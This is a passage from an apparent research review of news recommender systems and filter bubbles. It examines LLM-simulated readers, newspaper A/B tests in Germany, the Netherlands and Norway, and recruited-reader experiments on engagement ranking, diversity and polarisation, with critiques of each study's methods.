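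### Language models as readers

Researchers can use a large language model to simulate readers instead of writing a formula for clicks. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) traces this approach in recommender research to a 2023 system called RecAgent, and describes early attempts to simulate filter bubbles this way as limited in depth. The SimuLine team notes that RecAgent and a similar system could handle no more than 1,000 users.

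Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulation in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, with 5,000 artificial shoppers for Amazon's office products and 20,000 for its toys and games. A language model wrote a first-person profile for each shopper from a real purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, the model read the profile, the shopper's recent choices and a list of recommendations, then picked one item. The recommender retrained after every round, and the model periodically rewrote the profiles. Generative recommenders, which compose an item's code piece by piece instead of scoring every item, generally narrowed what shoppers saw less than two older systems did.

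Other simulations concern social media. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) had language models write posts and revise their opinions, scored from −1 to +1, after reading each other's posts. Recommending new contacts or posts from strangers generally left opinions more spread out and more extreme than making no recommendations, by up to 0.12 on either measure. The agents remember only their current opinion, so repetition cannot weaken an argument's effect on them. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) combines real tweets with invented personas to compare possible changes to a feed before they are tried on people.

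News has received less attention, but the survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) lists a 2025 simulator that trains news recommenders without real clicks by using a language model as the reader.

### Checking artificial readers against people

*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that language models simulating film viewers accept most suggestions whatever their stated tastes, while real users reject nearly half. This matters for feedback loops because rejections are evidence that a recommender has gone too far in one direction. The shoppers in the simulation by Yang and colleagues must choose something from every list, so they cannot reject a whole list.

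The descriptions researchers give the model can also have side effects. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changed what the user liked, which distorted the satisfaction scores. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) links polarisation in social simulations to how researchers construct the personas. If a prompt describes someone as a staunch conservative, the model may produce a caricature, and researchers may wrongly attribute the resulting polarisation to the recommender.

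Direct comparisons with people are more encouraging but mostly concern other tasks. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compared simulated users with real A/B tests of food recommendations and found that the simulated users resembled people more closely when the prompt included a realistic daily context. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) fitted simulated readers of science news to human participants' answers, but it measured what readers learned rather than which articles they chose. Earlier work reviewed in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) suggests that simulations may get the direction of an effect right but not its size, which an editor needs to know when deciding how many clicks to give up for variety.

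SimuLine, whose simulated readers run on formulas, tested its model on real clicks that it had held back. Given one article that a person had clicked and one that they had not, the model ranked the clicked one higher about 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This is a fair test of single choices, but SimuLine's main results depend on how tastes change over 100 rounds, and a week of clicks can reveal little about that.

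*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct check on the political simulations. In 2021 the team simulated readers with an earlier version of the data that Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee used, and found that recommendations became more extreme and less diverse. For the 2024 study, they gave articles from that collection to 102 people, 51 of whom used an ordinary recommender that learned only from their votes for or against each article.

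After 30 votes, these people's recommendations had not become more extreme. Average extremeness fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 2, a change small enough to be due to chance. But the diversity of stances fell by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the two predicted effects, only the loss of diversity appeared. This can happen because a list can narrow to moderately liberal articles as easily as to extreme ones.

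This was a single session of about an hour, so it cannot rule out a slower movement towards the extremes. Unlike the simulation by Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee, the recommender also limited the effect of feedback. Votes determined only 40 per cent of each article's score, and the other 60 per cent depended on how well the article matched participants' answers to an earlier questionnaire.

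## Field experiments on newspaper websites

A news site can run an A/B test on its ordinary readers. Because readers are assigned to versions of the page at random, a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the page. Most published tests report little besides clicks. Forbes.com, for example, compared 20 recommenders over five months in 2011 and 2012. The best one had a click-through rate of 1.4 per cent, against about 1 per cent for a list of popular recent articles, according to a review by Holzleitner and colleagues. News sites in Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have also examined how varied people's reading was. With personalisation, reading became narrower on the German site, while the Dutch and Norwegian sites reported that it became broader.

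### One slot on a German home page

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, describe an experiment at a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. The site had no paywall and earned most of its income from advertising. The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018 and covered about 155 million visits. A new visit began whenever someone reloaded the home page or returned after half an hour, and the system then randomly chose which of two versions to show. The same person could therefore see both versions on one day.

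Editors kept about 80 articles on the home page and decided their order. In the control version, everyone saw that order. In the other version, an algorithm chose the article for slot 4. The chosen article moved up by a median of ten places, and the articles it passed moved down. The first three articles stayed the same. The intervention was small, since slot 4 received about 3 per cent of the site's clicks.

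The algorithm's objective was a click on that slot. It used a method that Google engineers had published in 2010 for Google News, which scores categories of news rather than single articles. In simplified form, a category's score for a reader is

*T* × (*N* × *r* + *G*) / (*N* + *G*)

Here *T* is the category's share of all readers' recent clicks, and *N* is the number of clicks recorded for the reader. The ratio *r* is how often the reader chooses the category relative to the average, so *r* = 2 means twice as often. The constant *G* sets how many recorded clicks it takes to move the score away from the general trend. Suppose sport has 20 per cent of recent clicks, *r* is 2 and *G* is 10. The score for sport is 0.20 with no recorded clicks, 0.26 with 4 and 0.36 with 40. The algorithm showed an article from the category with the highest score.

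Over all visits, the algorithm's articles got 1.1 per cent fewer clicks than the editors' choices. Claussen and colleagues emphasise a gain of about 4 per cent, which comes from a model with user fixed effects that compares each person's visits to the algorithmic version with the same person's visits to the editors' version. This method removes stable differences between people, but it leaves out anyone who came only once. The algorithm had no history for those readers and did worst with them. The 4 per cent gain therefore describes returning readers, and the 1.1 per cent loss is more relevant to an editor deciding whether to give the slot to this algorithm for every visitor.

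Claussen and colleagues calculate that if clicks across the whole site rose by 3.75 per cent, advertising would bring in about $18,000 more a month, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's pay. This estimate calls for the same caution, because it applies a gain among returning readers on one slot to all readers and the entire page.

The algorithm improved quickly as it collected data. Editors did better for readers with up to three earlier visits, and the algorithm did better from about five. At 50 visits it got 18.5 per cent more clicks than the editors, and further visits added little. Clicks on the rest of the page followed the same pattern, so a poorly chosen fourth article seems to have put people off the others too.

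A programming error then showed how much the algorithm depended on fresh data. From 1 to 6 January 2018 the system loaded no new personal data, because the year was fixed in the code as 2017. Clicks on the slot fell to 11 per cent below the editors' version, and the algorithm's performance worsened each day. Readers with a long history were affected less. Performance probably declined because recent clicks partly reflect the week's stories, so they soon stop being a good guide to what someone wants next.

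Editors also did better relative to the algorithm on days with surprising news. During major developments in Germany's coalition talks, the algorithm's lead in clicks on political articles shrank but did not disappear. When German athletes won Olympic gold medals, the algorithm fell behind the editors on sports articles. It also fell behind overall on the 20% of days when demand for at least one category was unusually high.

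*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), the published version of the study, calculates that the best combination of editors and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 per cent. Experienced editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones, according to the university's summary, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023). A site could therefore show the editors' choice to people it has little data on and let the algorithm choose for regular readers.

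Editors at the site watched the traffic figures closely, and the categories they favoured on the home page mostly drew many readers, so the experiment did not compare clicks with purely editorial values. If the editors had cared less about clicks, the algorithm would probably have outperformed them by more.

### Measuring how concentrated reading is

The 2021 working paper also examined whether the algorithm narrowed what people read. It used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, an economic measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. For a reader, the index is the sum of the squared shares of their clicks in each category, so a higher number means narrower reading. Someone with five clicks on politics, three on sport and two on finance scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With eight, one and one, the score is 0.66, and a person who reads only politics scores 1. Economists often multiply the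 result by 10,000, which turns 0.38 into 3,800.

Claussen and colleagues calculated the index twice for each reader, once for clicks on slot 4 when the algorithm filled it and once for clicks when the editors filled it. The index was about 6 per cent higher with the algorithm. The increase was larger for people whose reading was already narrow before the experiment and for people who visited often.

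They interpret the link with visits as a "rabbit hole", in which the algorithm keeps reinforcing a person's preferences over time. But each reader has only one figure per version for the whole experiment, so the analysis compares frequent visitors with occasional ones and cannot track changes in any one reader. The same pattern would appear if nobody's tastes changed and the algorithm had better data on frequent visitors.

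The design would also tend to hide a lasting change in readers' tastes. If the algorithm had made a reader fonder of football, that reader would click on more football in the editors' version too, which would shrink the difference between the two versions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm matched existing preferences more closely, but weak evidence about whether a feedback loop changes those preferences.

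The index covers only this one slot, so it does not measure how much the change affects a person's reading as a whole. For example, a reader might click on 50 politics stories, 30 sport stories and 20 finance stories, with one click in each category coming from slot 4. If the algorithm turns all three of those clicks into politics, the index for the slot triples from 0.33 to 1, but the index for everything the person reads rises only from 0.38 to 0.39. The slot's figures are also erratic for individuals, because anyone who clicks on it just once scores 1, however wide their interests. This helps to explain why the average was as high as 0.75.

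The categories were broad, such as politics, sport and finance, so the index does not measure whether people read only one side of an argument. Readers clicked more on political stories in the slot under the algorithm, so part of the narrowing may have been towards politics. A newsroom that follows the participatory theory of democracy might welcome that. The shift towards politics was larger in German states where more people had voted for far-right and far-left parties, but a state's election result is weak evidence of an individual reader's opinions.

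These diversity results also appear to be missing from the published article. Its abstract describes the comparison of clicks and the new estimate of 13 per cent, but neither the abstract nor Kizielewicz's summary mentions a finding on diversity. The published version of *The Editor and the Algorithm* omits most of the working paper's references to research on echo chambers and polarisation. The results weren't necessarily wrong, since Peukert and colleagues may have dropped them to concentrate on editors and algorithms. But anyone who cites the narrowing is relying on the working paper, and the article's publication in a journal is not evidence for it.

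Registration doesn't add much protection either. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) filed *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* in a public register of trials, naming clicks as the primary outcome and mentioning shifts between article categories as a further question. They filed it in June 2019, more than a year after collecting the data, so the entry does not rule out that they chose the diversity measure after seeing the results.

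### Two studies at a Dutch financial newspaper

Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), a Dutch financial newspaper, studied its own recommender twice in 2019. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* describes how the system estimated the chance that a reader would click on an article by comparing its text, tags and authors with those of articles the reader had opened before. The system retrained every night on data from the previous seven days. For a month, 115 volunteers who used the site heavily saw their top five recent recommendations in a box near the top of the front page. Another box lower down held five articles they might have missed that week, and a separate page listed all their recommendations.

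The team compared each reader's top five with the five articles that editors were highlighting for everyone at the same moment. Its measure was intra-list diversity, the average difference between all the pairs of articles in a list:

diversity = Σ [1 − similarity(*i*, *j*)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

The sum includes every pair of articles, and a list of *n* articles has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of five has ten. If three of the five come from the markets section, one from politics and one from technology, three pairs share a section and seven do not, so the diversity by section is 0.7. The team calculated similarity separately for sections, tags, authors and the wording of the articles.

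It then compared what the volunteers opened in July, before the recommender started, with what they opened in August. The table shows both comparisons, and all the differences are statistically significant.

| Diversity by | Editors' five | Recommended five | Reading in July | Reading in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 0.605 | 0.737 | 0.484 | 0.514 |
| Tags | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.622 | 0.666 |
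| Authors | 0.929 | 0.872 | 0.583 | 0.623 |
| Wording | 0.115 | 0.136 | 0.257 | 0.246 |

The recommended lists were clearly more varied by section than the editors' lists but less varied by author, probably because the system relied heavily on authors to predict clicks. The volunteers' reading became more varied in August on every measure except wording, and FD's team concluded that the recommender had led to this change.

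The before-and-after comparison cannot support that conclusion because it had no control group. The news was different in August, and the team reported lower traffic than usual. The newspaper also changed the layout of its recommendations several times during the test and was running other experiments on the page. Any of these could have changed what people opened. If the team had also tracked similar readers who saw no recommendations, it could have subtracted the change in their reading over the same period.

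The table gives another reason to doubt that the recommendations caused the change. If they had, the diversity of what people read should have moved in the same direction as the diversity of the recommended lists. It did when diversity was measured by section and tags, but not when it was measured by author or wording. The recommended lists were narrower than the editors' by author, but reading became broader. Reading became less varied in wording, although the recommended lists were more varied than the editors'.

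The results on coverage are easier to interpret because they describe the recommendations themselves. FD published about 70 articles a day. Over a day's updates, the editors' selection covered 30 per cent of them (about 21), while a single reader's top five covered only 12 per cent (about eight). Across all 115 readers, however, the top fives covered 77 per cent (about 54). With personalisation, each reader was therefore recommended less of the day's news, as critics of filter bubbles fear, but more of it was recommended to at least one reader, which could help a publisher whose articles are being neglected.

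### Mixing recency with predicted interest

FD's other study was a proper experiment. From 25 November to 4 December 2019, the newspaper randomly assigned 1,108 long-standing readers, who had all opted in, to the ordinary recommender or to one that also favoured new articles. Editors and developers had agreed that the system should always offer fresh news. The new version re-ranked articles by a weighted sum that counted predicted interest and recency equally, with

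recency = 1 − 1/[1 + log(1 + *h*)]

where *h* is the number of hours from the start of the test to the article's publication.

The re-ranked lists changed more as new stories came out. They were slightly more diverse (0.092 against 0.085), while coverage did not differ significantly. These figures describe the lists, and although the team writes that it steered people to more "dynamic" reading, it does not report how fresh the articles they opened were.

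The effect of the recency formula also weakened during the test, because the formula measures publication time from the start of the test rather than back from the present. With natural logarithms, an article published 24 hours into the test scores 0.76 points more for recency than one published at the beginning. Being a day newer adds 0.03 points on the second day and less than 0.003 by the tenth. For much of the test, the two versions may therefore have differed less than the equal weights suggest.

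FD scored accuracy by how near the top of the list the clicked articles appeared, with 1 being perfect. With recency included, accuracy rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in the box of recent news, but fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in the box of missed articles and from 0.498 to 0.474 on the separate page. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the team concluded that it had added an editorial value "without loss of accuracy".

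This claim goes further than the data. When a difference is not statistically significant, chance could explain it, but a real difference is still possible. The drop on the separate page was about 5 per cent, which some newsrooms would care about. To show that there was no important loss, FD would have had to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, perhaps 2 per cent, and then show that the margin of error excluded anything worse. The study does show that a newsroom can give half the weight to another value without an obvious collapse in accuracy.

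The team had also considered re-ranking for diversity, but this would have required comparing many articles at once for each reader, which slowed the page down. Recency needs only an article's publication time, so a newsroom may end up pursuing the editorial value that is easiest to compute.

### A fifth of the score at Aftenposten

The test at Aftenposten was much larger. For 34 days from 30 November 2023, the newspaper randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to its existing ranking or to the version in which the personal score had a weight of 0.20. Unlike the German site, Aftenposten kept each person in the same group throughout. Holzleitner and colleagues analysed mobile use by about 56,000 of the subscribers, after removing suspected bots and people who had clicked on nothing. They also excluded articles that editors had placed by hand or that nobody had opened.

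The click-through rate rose by 14.6 per cent, from 0.524 to 0.601, mostly because people scrolled past fewer articles. The average reader saw 11.7 per cent fewer articles and clicked on 1.2 per cent more. Holzleitner and colleagues take the reduced scrolling as a sign that people found interesting articles sooner. That is plausible, but an advertiser would gain much less than the 14.6 per cent rise suggests. The articles do not seem to have been clickbait, because readers abandoned 1.5 per cent of them almost immediately in both groups and read about half of the average article.

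Personalisation increased the number of different articles shown across all readers. On an average day, the existing ranking showed its group of readers 142 different articles, of which 128 got at least one click. The personalised version showed 245, of which 229 got a click. The share of a reader's clicks that went to the most popular articles fell from 87.6 to 84.0 per cent.

The spread of articles across sections changed less, becoming slightly more even. The Gini coefficient, where 0 is a perfectly even spread, fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for articles displayed and from 0.552 to 0.542 for articles opened.

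These coefficients pool the clicks of everyone in a group. If half the subscribers read only sport and the other half only politics, the group's clicks would be split evenly between the two sections, even though each person's reading would be as narrow as possible. The results therefore show that the readership as a whole spread out over more of the newspaper, but they can't show whether individual subscribers became better informed, as Holzleitner and colleagues expect them to in the long run.

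News about Oslo fell from third to eighth place among the sections displayed most, and politics fell from ninth place to outside the top ten. The weekend magazine rose from fifth to third, and the debate section from eighth to sixth. A more even spread across sections can therefore reduce exposure for subjects that a newspaper considers it a duty to cover. The analysis excludes stories that editors placed by hand, so subscribers may have seen some of the missing local and political news among those stories.

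Aftenposten kept the personalised ranking after the test. The Fix later reported that combining existing rankings with editor-controlled personalisation raised subscribers' click-through rate for front-page articles by roughly 25 per cent. No major news event occurred during the 34 days, so the test cannot show whether Aftenposten's system handles surprising news as poorly as the German algorithm. The heavy weight it gives to recent popularity should help, because a widely read breaking story rises for every subscriber.

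### Why one site narrowed and others broadened

The three sites compared different things, as the table shows.

| | German site | FD in August | Aftenposten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Editors' choice for the same slot | Editors' five highlights, and reading in July | A ranking based mainly on popularity |
| What was personal | One article | Two lists of five and a separate page | Up to 90% of the page, with a weight of 0.20 |
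| Whose variety | Each reader's clicks on the slot, over the whole test | Each list, and each reader's clicks in a day | All readers' clicks together |
| Result | Concentration up by 6% | Reading more varied on three measures of four | Clicks slightly more even across sections |

The choice of formula explains little of the disagreement. If every article belongs to one section, the intra-list diversity of *n* articles equals (1 − *H*) × *n*/(*n* − 1), where *H* is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the same articles. The list with three articles on markets, one on politics and one on technology has an index of 0.44, so its intra-list diversity is 0.56 × 5/4, or 0.7 as before. For any one set of articles, the two measures therefore always show variety moving in the same direction.

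The result depends on which articles go into the calculation. If editors devote all five highlights each day to the biggest story, and that story comes from a different section on each of five days, every list has a diversity of 0. Over the five days, however, the concentration index is only 0.20, because each section gets a fifth of the articles. If a recommender instead offers one reader two articles on banking, two on technology and one on politics every day, each list has a diversity of 0.8, but the index over the five days is 0.36. The recommender's selection is more varied each day but more concentrated over the five days, so FD's method would correctly record broadening and the German method would correctly record narrowing.

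The results also depend on what each system was compared with. The German algorithm replaced an editor's choice, which varied in subject with the news. Aftenposten's personal score reduced the influence of a ranking that already took 75 per cent of its weight from clicks and sent everyone to the same popular articles. Almost any personal element would lead readers to more varied articles than that ranking did. The Norwegian result is evidence that personalisation can counteract a popularity ranking, but it does not show that personalised pages are more varied than pages arranged by editors.

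An algorithm that fills a single slot can also offer less variety than one that fills a list. If a reader's predicted interest is 0.6 for politics and 0.4 for sport, the best guess for a single slot is always politics, whereas a list of five has room for both. Position matters too, because people click more on what they see first. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, the top article in a randomly ordered list of ten got 17.8 per cent of clicks and the bottom one 7.8 per cent. A narrow selection therefore has more influence near the top of the page than further down.

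The objective is the hardest of these factors to isolate. All three recommenders predicted clicks or learned from them, yet they produced different results, so an engagement objective does not by itself determine whether people read a narrower range of news. The weight given to that objective may have mattered, since predicted clicks alone decided what appeared in the German slot, whereas the personal score was only a fifth of the total at Aftenposten. But the sites also differed in many other ways, including their readers and layouts. Isolating the objective's effect requires changing it while keeping the rest of the page the same, as FD did when it added recency.

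### Newer tests of competing recommenders

In *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) re-ranked recommendations on a large news platform to increase the diversity of articles within each list. They used the language model BERT to judge how similar two articles were. In a two-week A/B test, the recommended articles became less alike and the click-through rate rose. In a follow-up study, users also rated the diversified recommendations as more relevant.

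This finding contradicts the usual assumption that variety reduces clicks, but it could arise because readers want different subjects on different visits. Suppose a reader wants politics on 50 per cent of visits and sport on another 30 per cent. Scoring each article separately fills a five-article list with politics, which suits the reader on half of all visits. Replacing two of those articles with sport raises that to 80 per cent. Adding subjects the reader never wants should bring no further benefit. A list can also contain articles that differ in wording but share one political viewpoint.

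Holzleitner and colleagues review an earlier experiment from 2018, in which Zheng and colleagues tested a recommender based on reinforcement learning for a month in a commercial news app. It led to more clicks and more diverse reading than the systems they compared it with. Mathematical models suggest that a system that plans ahead might steer readers towards whatever makes them easier to predict. Zheng and colleagues found no sign of narrowing, but such an effect could take more than a month to appear, and a measure of variety would not detect a change in opinions.

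Live tests can also overturn the choice of model. Hauck and colleagues expected a modern neural network to predict viewers' choices best on the German broadcaster ARD's video service. In an A/B test, a much simpler method, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, did best on both engagement and public-service measures. At the newspaper Ekstra Bladet, Kruse and colleagues' ZoRRO system beat a neural model called NRMS on past data. But in a six-day live test in November 2024, NRMS had the highest estimated click-through rate, while ZoRRO's recommendations were slightly less diverse (0.54 against 0.55) and concentrated more on the news section.

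## Controlled experiments with recruited readers

Newspapers' click logs do not record what readers believe, and few publishers let outsiders experiment on their front pages. So some researchers build their own small news service or feed, recruit people to use it and survey them. This lets them choose what the ranking optimises for and keep the rest of the page the same.

### A ranking that changes as people click

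In October 2025, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* reported two experiments on a feedback loop in which rewarding likes and shares pushes extreme articles up the ranking. Germano and colleagues had modelled a similar loop.

The first experiment ran in May and June 2025 with 432 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They saw lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each list had ten articles about one event, two from each of five political positions, in random order. Participants stated their position on the topic, clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

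Each position higher in the list made an article about 9 per cent more likely to be clicked. Centrists picked centrist articles about 40 per cent of the time, and people with extreme views picked articles matching their position about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. People with extreme views would have liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, while everyone else would have liked or shared 30 to 40 per cent.

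In the second experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed after every visit. A click counted for one point and a like or share added η more, as in Germano and colleagues' model. In one version, η was zero and everybody saw the same ranking. In the other, η was 100, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate rankings based only on their own group's behaviour.

An invented example shows the effect of such a large η. Suppose a centrist article gets 60 clicks, 30 per cent of which lead to a like, and a partisan article gets 40 clicks, half of which lead to a like. Their scores are 60 + 18η and 40 + 20η, so the partisan article scores higher once η exceeds 10. At η = 100, it scores 2,040 to the centrist article's 1,860, despite having a third fewer clicks.

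The table gives the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Left-wing participants | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Centrist participants | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Right-wing participants | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

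When the ranking was personalised and rewarded likes, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often, mostly in place of centrist ones. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, although the shift on climate change could be due to chance. The gap between what the two sides read grew on every topic except gender.

This tests the feedback loop more directly than showing people a list fixed in advance, which lets researchers see how people react to it but not how those reactions change the next list. Here the participants' own clicks and likes produced the rankings, and they could have behaved in a way that kept centrist articles on top. But each person saw only one list per topic, so any clicks and likes that had shaped it came from other participants. The team also did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

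The experiment also varied personalisation and the rewarding of likes together, so it cannot separate their effects. The team's simulations, which used the habits measured in the first experiment, suggest that personalisation drives the two sides apart more than rewarding likes does. There were only three rankings per topic for each version, and the significance tests treated every click as independent even though clicks within a ranking influenced one another. The consistent direction of the results across topics is therefore more convincing than the individual p-values.

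### The same person on a second visit

In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025) tested whether a person's own choices narrow what they want next, which requires bringing the same people back. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, and 166 completed two sessions 48 hours apart. In the first session, everyone saved at least five articles. In the second, 70 per cent of the articles in one group's feed counted as similar to the saved ones, compared with 30 per cent in the other group's.

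Readers of the similar and dissimilar feeds liked the articles they chose about equally (4.15 and 4.34 out of 5), and their interest in 12 news topics did not measurably change. The average number of clicks fell from 5.85 to 5.51 with the similar feed and from 5.75 to 4.06 with the dissimilar one. The team calls the difference between these declines non-significant, but its p-value is 0.045, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Similar articles may have kept people clicking without pleasing them more. The evidence for or against this is weak because clicks in the second session varied enormously from person to person.

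The two feeds may also have differed less than their labels suggest. An article's score was 0.6 times its similarity to the saved articles plus 0.4 times a bonus for freshness, and articles scoring 0.5 or more counted as similar. If the bonus runs from 0 to 1, a brand-new article needed a similarity of only 0.17 to qualify. Participants did notice a difference, though, and said that 71 per cent of the articles in the similar feed were familiar, against 36 per cent in the other. The system updated each person's profile only once, so the study covers a single cycle of the feedback loop.

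*Is this a click towards diversity?* (Loecherbach, Welbers and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer study. In late 2019, 247 Dutch participants spent about two weeks using a website that showed nine current stories at a time, and made almost 23,000 choices. One group got random stories. For two others, a recommender chose six of the nine stories, by similarity to earlier choices in one group and by topic in the other. People in a fourth group set their own topics.

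Readers in the experiment tired of a topic, but only briefly. People who had often chosen a topic over the previous three days were much more likely to choose it again, whereas choosing it often in the past hour made them less likely to. Across all topics, readers who had taken every chance to read about a topic in the past hour had 17 per cent lower odds of choosing it next than readers who had taken none. For foreign politics, the odds were 52 per cent lower. These reductions would lower a 30 per cent chance of choosing the topic to 26 and 17 per cent respectively. Boredom can therefore weaken the feedback loop within a visit, but it doesn't cancel a habit that lasts for days.

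Personalisation also reduced the number of stories people opened. The median participant opened 94 stories in the random group, 71 and 58 in the two recommender groups, and 56 in the group that set its own topics. Loecherbach and colleagues suggest that people with personalised pages found what they wanted sooner. A publisher that judged the four versions by clicks per person would choose the random one. But participants had to collect 80 points by reading and rating stories before they could finish the study, so these numbers partly reflect the points system.

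Among people who set their own topics, those with broad interests read more broadly than those with narrow interests. The other groups showed no such link. Giving readers more control, as Bernstein and colleagues recommend, could therefore widen the gap between people who already seek variety and people who don't, although only 42 people in the experiment set their own topics.

### Five ways to rank the same posts

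Unlike these experiments, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) measured political beliefs before and after exposure to short argumentative posts paraphrased from social media. A later version with the same title appeared in April 2026, but the participants took part in 2023.

First, about 500 Americans voted 72 posts up or down, 12 on each of six topics. Then about 1,000 others gave their belief on each topic as a number from 0 to 100, saw three of the posts and gave their belief again. Burton and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the three posts:

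- Random ranking drew them by lot.
- Engagement ranking took the posts with the most votes, up or down, from everybody.
- Personalised engagement ranking took the posts with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side.
- Bridging ranking took the posts whose upvotes were split most evenly between liberals and conservatives.
- Intelligence ranking took posts that the other side had upvoted and the participant's own side had passed over.

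For the three topics with no right answer, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, the team measured consensus by the variance of beliefs. If half a group answers 20 and half answers 80, the variance is 900. If they move to 30 and 70, it falls to 400.

The other three topics were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. For these, the team measured the error of the group's average belief and the average error of its members. Suppose half the group says 20, half says 60, and the event does not happen. The group's average of 40 has a squared error of 1,600, while the members' squared errors average 2,000. The difference of 400 is the variance of the members' answers, so a group can be fairly accurate as a whole while its members disagree.

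The team then repeatedly drew groups of 100 from each condition and compared them. The table shows how often the bridging or intelligence group did better than a group from another condition. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence: group accuracy | Intelligence: individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
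| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence | 33% | – | – |

Personalised engagement ranking did worse than every alternative on all three measures. Yet participants found its posts the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes, so choosing a ranking by user satisfaction would have meant choosing the one with the worst effects. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines a related mismatch between what young adults engage with and what they say they want.

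The case for the two alternatives is weaker. Bridging ranking produced less consensus than random posts, and intelligence ranking was less accurate than ordinary engagement ranking. In this experiment, the harm seems to have come from showing people what their own side liked rather than from rewarding engagement as such. The University of Copenhagen's press release *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) says that intelligence ranking improved accuracy over "both random and engagement-based ranking", but this is true of engagement ranking only when it is personalised. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) is more careful, noting that neither alternative was best in every situation and that results varied greatly by topic.

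The percentages also look more decisive than they are. Each condition had only about 200 people, so drawing thousands of groups from them adds no new evidence. A small difference between conditions can put one condition's groups ahead most of the time, because averages of 100 people vary little. Everybody in the engagement condition saw the same three posts on a topic, so one persuasive post could have decided the result. The accuracy results depend on only three events. For example, a post that made people more confident that July 2023 would be hot counted as informative because that month turned out to be the hottest on record.

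### Diverse news and political attitudes

Two studies used whole news articles and lasted longer. For *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), Heitz, Lischka and colleagues built an app that combined stories from six Swiss news outlets and hid the source of each one. Participants used it for five weeks. One group got the newest stories first, a second got stories that matched its political position, and a third got stories from across the political spectrum. The software placed each story on that spectrum by averaging its readers' political positions, giving extra weight to readers who liked it. A story's placement therefore reflects who read and liked it, which may differ from the position the story argues for.

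People with the diverse feed found the app about as useful as people with the matching feed. Diverse news was also associated with more tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservatives. But only 28 people in the diverse group and 35 in the matching group reached the final survey. Heitz and colleagues invited only people who had used the app for at least three hours or rated many articles, which reduced the sample from 265 to 151. If the diverse feed put off the least tolerant people, those who remained would seem more tolerant even if nobody had changed.

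The second study, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023), took place during a state election in Lower Saxony, Germany. One version of its news app gave priority to news about small parties, applying the deliberative idea that different voices deserve equal space. The app drew on four regional and two national newspapers (University of Hamburg, *When AI Selects Political News*). In *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, Lischka, Heitz and colleagues (2023) compare 78 people who used this version with 65 who got the news as published.

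The first group saw more news about small parties and read more about the Greens, the Liberals and the smallest parties. The groups also differed in their knowledge of the Liberals and the far right, but not in their party preferences. They differed in their votes for the Social Democrats, which the team attributed to party preferences rather than to the app. However, the team's analysis controlled for preferences measured after people had used the app, so if the app affected votes by changing preferences, the analysis could have hidden that effect.

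The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a politically important effect. For a party with about 30 per cent support, a study of this size would reliably detect an effect only if the party's vote share differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two versions. The results are therefore better evidence that prominence affects reading than that it leaves votes unchanged. *Divided by the Algorithm?* (Ludwig, Grote and colleagues, 2023) also reports limited effects of news recommendations on affective, ideological and perceived polarisation.

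### Offering variety and having it read

In the Dutch study by Loecherbach and colleagues, the correlation between the variety of topics people were offered and the variety they read was 0.44, so differences in the variety offered accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in the variety read (0.44² = 0.19). Even that share may overstate the influence of the offer, because in the personalised groups what people read also determined what the system offered them next.

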